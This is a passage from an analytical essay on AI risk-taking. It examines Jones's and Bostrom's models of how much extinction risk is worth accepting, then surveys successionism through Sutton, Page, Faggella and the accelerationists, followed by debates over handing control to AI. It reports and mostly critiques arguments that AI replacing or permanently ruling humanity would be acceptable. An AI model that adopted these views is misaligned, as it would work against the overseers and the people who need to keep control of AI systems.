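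Jones also considers people for whom extra money loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If *γ* is 2, the well-being from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. The value of a year of life becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. They should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, with a risk of about 2%.

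If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the model should use AI, because a 2% chance of losing something worth six years of consumption is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% gain. Jones also assumes no economic growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year to the model and found that people should then use AI for less time, and in some cases not at all.

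Longer life changes the result. In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI or do without it for good, and the risk of extinction comes all at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the yearly chance of dying may also fall by half, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

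| How fast extra money loses its value | AI brings wealth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones's explanation is that longer life is "in the same units" as the danger. A person with plenty of money gains little from ten times as much, so the extra money does little to offset the risk of losing her life. Extra years give her more of what she is risking.

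Most of the 26.5% comes from longer life, as a short calculation shows. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. Adding the 1% death rate gives 2%, so the value of the future is about 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and raises the value to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Fifty is 75% of 67, so a 25% risk of extinction would just cancel out the benefit of longer lives, even if people became no richer. The extra wealth adds only 1.5 percentage points to the risk that the most cautious people in the table should accept.

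If AI immediately brought infinite wealth but did not lengthen life, people with *γ* at 3 should still accept a risk of only 2.6%.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk in his model. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every future generation would live longer too. This seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste* because people in Jones's second model must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it means shorter lives for all their descendants. If they could wait for a safer version, their descendants would get the longer lives anyway. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

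He also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he says that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk.

Both men assume that additional years of life keep most of their value, apart from discounting. Bostrom does allow for people caring less about each further year. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and he uses estimates from health economics to represent this caution. In his simple model, these estimates lower the 97% limit only to about 93%. They also describe how people feel about lives of ordinary length, and may be of little use in judging a choice between 500 years and 1,000.

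If extra years of life lost value as quickly as extra money does in Jones's cautious cases, they would justify much less risk. Some people believe something like this: they think dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom admits that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, but he thinks the people who hold it mistake the illnesses of old age for a lack of interest in living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people still want to live, but much weaker evidence about whether someone would want a ninth century of life as much as the first.

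### Does anyone build AI for this reason?

In these models, someone who judges the odds correctly could still accept a large danger for the hope of a long life. They could do so for the hope of wealth only if extra money lost its value to them slowly as they got richer. But investors who want to profit from AI may ignore the harm to other people, as the companies in the two-company race did, rather than decide that the risk is worth taking for humanity. The founder in Bostrom's model, by contrast, counts everyone alive and still goes ahead.

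Amodei's published figures are consistent with this reasoning. He thinks AI could double lifespans to about 150, which would give someone with 40 years left about 115 years instead. On Bostrom's simple formula, that gain would justify accepting any chance below 65% that everyone dies. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe far lower, at 10–25%, and that includes catastrophes that people would survive.

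But Amodei does not argue this way. He says AI can be made safe, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who followed the simple formula would have no reason to stop at a risk of 25%. Perhaps Amodei counts future generations, or thinks it wrong to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. He might also avoid the argument because it would sound monstrous coming from the head of an AI company, so his silence is only weak evidence that it does not persuade him.

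Bostrom's paper cites Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* among its sources for what superintelligence could do for medicine. Häggström fears that reading Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to continue developing AI. The paper can't explain why Amodei began working on AI, because he had been doing so for more than a decade before it appeared.

We could look for this motive in how a developer's plans respond to events. If she accepts the danger for the sake of longer life, a treatment that slowed ageing without general AI should make her willing to wait much longer. News that safety research had stalled might make her hurry. Growing older or falling ill should also make her more impatient. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are in their early forties and probably have about 40 years left, which is the figure Bostrom uses. If one of them wanted long life above all else, thought the risk was 50%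 and expected it to fall by 10% a year, he should be content to wait until his early fifties.

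## Do some builders not count being replaced as a loss?

A few people in AI say they would not mind if machines replaced humanity, though hardly anyone who runs an AI company has said so in public. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. In Bostrom's model, a founder needs the hope of living 1,400 more years to justify risking everyone's death. A successionist could accept that risk without the hope of a longer life, because she expects the machines to carry on what she most cares about.

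### Child, next step or worthy successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the gentlest version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He called intelligent machines "the children of our minds" and expected people to live off their labour for a time and then fade away, like aged parents. He thought little had to be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect the children to hasten their deaths, and many of the people who would fade away have human children too.

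Richard Sutton thinks humans will lose their lead whether they like it or not. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and works at Keen Technologies, a company that aims to build general AI. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
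3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will take over. He accepts that this could turn out well or badly, but encourages people to think positively about it. He says people can choose to see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate what they achieve. In his February talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he said people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

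His first step is open to doubt, because countries have limited nuclear testing without a world government. A limit on AI might have to last much longer, though. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton thought humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Hinton offered this as the worst case and a reason for people to cooperate to stop it.

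Effective accelerationists want to speed the process up. Their founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls the movement a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Some people who use the movement's label may not believe this, since it also appeals to those who only want fewer rules and faster growth.

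Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises symposiums on the subject, wants AI so powerful and wise that people would be glad to let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", according to a WIRED report quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". On this view, greater power alone would not entitle an AI to replace us.

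### What Page is supposed to have said to Musk

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, the company that bought DeepMind, is the most powerful person whom others describe as a successionist. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark remembered Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* adds that Page thought restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win.

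*Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a press account in which Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The word, more often spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics, where it describes people who care less about a creature's suffering just because of its species.

Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Reuters report, carried by Aaj TV as *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Page does not appear to have replied publicly to this testimony or to the earlier accounts.

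Musk and Page probably did argue about digital minds, since Tegmark described the argument years before the trial. The harshest words attributed to Page rest on Musk's testimony, and Musk had a reason to make him sound alarming, because his case depended partly on the claim that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google. A person can also want freedom for digital minds, and expect them to treat us well, without thinking it fine for everyone to die.

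Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The dates make this doubtful. According to the press account, Page insulted him at the celebration of his 44th birthday, which fell at the end of June 2015. Altman had already written to Musk in May about getting someone other than Google to build general AI first, so the insult can't have given Altman the idea, though it may have strengthened Musk's resolve.

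### Why replacement might not be a loss

Page's reported insult contains the start of an argument that most successionists share. They believe that a mind's species doesn't affect how much it matters, and that AI minds could have more of whatever makes minds matter, such as happiness or understanding. They conclude that a world in which AI replaced humans need not be worse than ours, and might be better.

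Many people who dislike the conclusion would accept the first premise. It would be wrong to kill an intelligent, friendly alien, even though it isn't human. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects to the idea that AI could be more valuable than us by asking, "more valuable to whom?" She thinks value is always value to someone, and we are valuable to us. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to judge value from the universe's point of view. But a conscious AI would presumably be valuable to itself, so by her reasoning both humans and the AI would have a claim, and her reply doesn't settle what to do if those claims conflict.

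The argument also has a gap. If AI minds could have wonderful lives, that is a reason to create them, but not by itself a reason to lose the people who already exist. A couple who expect their child to be happier than the neighbours have no reason to want the neighbours gone. A successionist still has to show that there isn't room for both AI minds and people.

Torres, who opposes the whole project, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that superior beings would see ordinary humans as useless and a drain on resources, so our species would soon die out. Torres applies this to people such as Altman, who would rather merge with machines than have machines replace us. The argument is a reason to worry about what powerful successors would do, but it doesn't show that people who hope to merge with machines want everyone else to die. Someone who hopes for coexistence could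 try to build machines with the same goal.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Faggella's case depends on AI having experiences. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggests that AI could carry the flame further. If the machines feel nothing, replacing us would put the flame out, and no one would enjoy any cities they built or theorems they proved.

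Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a machine could be conscious. *The History of AI Rights Research* describes Daniel Dennett and John Searle as two of the most cited. Dennett thought a machine could in principle be conscious, because people are themselves immensely complicated machines made of tiny "robotic parts". Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering questions written in Chinese. The person gives answers that look fluent but understands none of them. In the same way, a computer might imitate a mind without having one, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain.

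In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed testing whether a robot has feelings by teaching it English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it. Language models have made this test much less useful. They learned English from people who do have feelings, so a model might say yes because people would, and nobody knows how to check whether that answer is honest.

In October 2026, during a debate about Anthropic's new rule against repeated cruelty to its models, Musk wrote that "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*). The rule makes sense as a precaution even to someone who doubts that the models feel anything, because being polite to a machine takes little effort. But if we let machines replace us and they turn out to feel nothing, we lose everything. Uncertainty about whether AI can feel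 is therefore a reason to treat it kindly and also a reason not to let it replace us.

### Would its values be worth having?

Patel pressed Sutton on what the successors would want. He argued that calling AIs our offspring doesn't make them safe to hand power to, since the Nazis were human and we would be horrified to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. When Sutton said that humanity's record was poor and he was open to change, Patel answered that Russians had good reason to get rid of the tsar but still needed to ask what would come next. He suggested giving AI sound values, such as honesty, the way parents teach children without planning their whole lives.

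Sutton asked in reply whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He also warned against "entitlement", the idea that humans were here first and should always have things their way. People do disagree about values. But if that means nobody can say which values are better, then nobody can say that AI's values would be an improvement, and the case for welcoming a successor gets weaker too.

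Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance a successor would have experiences and, if it did, a 20% chance its values would be worth having. Replacement would then have only a 10% chance of leaving anything good behind. Judged by expected value, it would be worthwhile only if a good successor's future were worth more than ten times as much as ours, even if we ignore the chance that the machines would suffer.

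Some successionists would say it could be worth a million times as much, so even a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough. This argument has the same weakness as counting a 1% chance of living for 1,400 years as 14 years. It also leaves out the option of waiting, which would lose us little if humanity's future is long. So unless something else is likely to destroy us first, a careful successionist should want humans to keep control until they know whether the machines are conscious and decent.

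### Who gets to choose?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This seems to conflict with his argument that succession is inevitable, because a choice is not really voluntary if refusing makes no difference.

The problem of consent is worse here than in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. People who objected to his gamble would still share the long life if it succeeded, but people who object to being replaced lose even if everything goes to plan, and the benefit goes to a machine. At a gathering that Samuel attended after one of Faggella's symposiums, a biologist said that only a select group of people would make it through a merger with AI, presumably without having asked the others whether they consented.

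### What evidence could change a successionist's mind

A successionist can estimate the danger correctly and still make no effort to prevent it. Safety tests, forecasts and warnings from colleagues will not change her mind, because they all concern how likely humans are to be replaced, and she disagrees about how bad that would be.

Other kinds of evidence might move her, depending on why she welcomes a successor.

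| Her view | How she sees losing control | What might change her conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AI is humanity's child | As a parent letting go | Signs that the machines would harm people or forget them |
| AI is the next step, and nobody should resist it | As something that was coming anyway | A workable agreement to stop it, if she accepts it only because she thinks it inevitable |
| AI must first prove worthy | As a disaster if it happens too early | Signs that the machines lack experiences or wisdom |

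Someone who agrees with Faggella therefore has good reason to support safety research now, because a careless company could lose control to a powerful but unworthy machine. An effective accelerationist who believes the universe favours intelligence has much less reason to support it.

We can't tell how much of Sutton's opposition to controls comes from his view of succession, because he has other possible reasons for it. Shanghai's government reported a talk he gave there in 2025 under the title *AI fear exaggerated*, so he may disagree with Hinton about the danger as well as about whether being replaced would be a loss. He has also said that many calls for safety are "really calls for centralised control", which he expects authorities to abuse, according to NUS News, a university outlet in Singapore. Someone who wanted humans to stay in charge for ever could share that fear.

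Successionism may also be a result of building AI rather than a reason for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build something they believe is dangerous feel a tension and look for a way to resolve it. They may decide that the risk is low, that it is better for good people to build AI first, or, less commonly, that successionism is right. If this is correct, wishful thinking can change what people value as well as what they expect. One could test the idea by asking successionists whether they held the view before they took their jobs.

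### Giving up control without dying out

Some people would accept losing control but not extinction. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters of the idea compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once the machine is clearly safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

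An irreversible handover to AI would be a loss of control, even if everyone lived comfortably afterwards. Not everyone who expects this welcomes it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. He counts it as a loss but seems resigned to it.

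Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

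The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) sets his denial beside two earlier remarks. In February he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. Mills makes clear that the second remark was about research laboratories. Both remarks fit his distinction, since a hospital or laboratory can take a task back. But if enough institutions lost that ability, many sensible decisions to delegate could add up to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

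Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders that Amodei supports a handover to AI. Even if Williams is right, this is not evidence that Amodei would accept the end of humanity.

### How many decision-makers think this way?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the leaders or staff of AI companies about successionism, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in New York. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel afterwards that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. This is good evidence that at least one researcher holds such a view. Attendance is much weaker evidence of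 support, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

People who have looked into the view generally call it rare. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold it, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Shapiro, who used to believe it himself, describes its supporters as a growing but still small group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that all humans could disappear if something better took our place, but she doesn't think the view is common. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, which is not the same as supporting replacement. The estimate is her impression, from an essay she wrote three weeks after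 moving to San Francisco.

Among the heads of leading AI companies, Musk has come closest to endorsing succession. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post that *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces.

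Several critics took this to mean that he was ready to see machines replace people. It may mean only that he has come to admire something he once feared. The post does not mention extinction, and a bootloader that stops running need not be deleted. Five months earlier he had told a jury that Page's indifference to human survival was "insane", and that his own company Neuralink aimed at a symbiosis of humans and AI. If the critics are right, he has adopted much of the view he says he founded OpenAI to oppose.

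Others have rejected the idea, or at least hesitated to accept it. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. When an interviewer asked Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first backer, in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, notes that Thiel then said he wanted technology to transform people radically, which suggests that he was unsure what would count as human.

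These denials are only weak evidence, because a chief executive who welcomed humanity's replacement would have good reason to hide it. Amodei himself called rivals' talk about human control "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". An anonymous survey of people who can approve the training of a new model would be better evidence, especially if it had separate questions about handing over control and about extinction.
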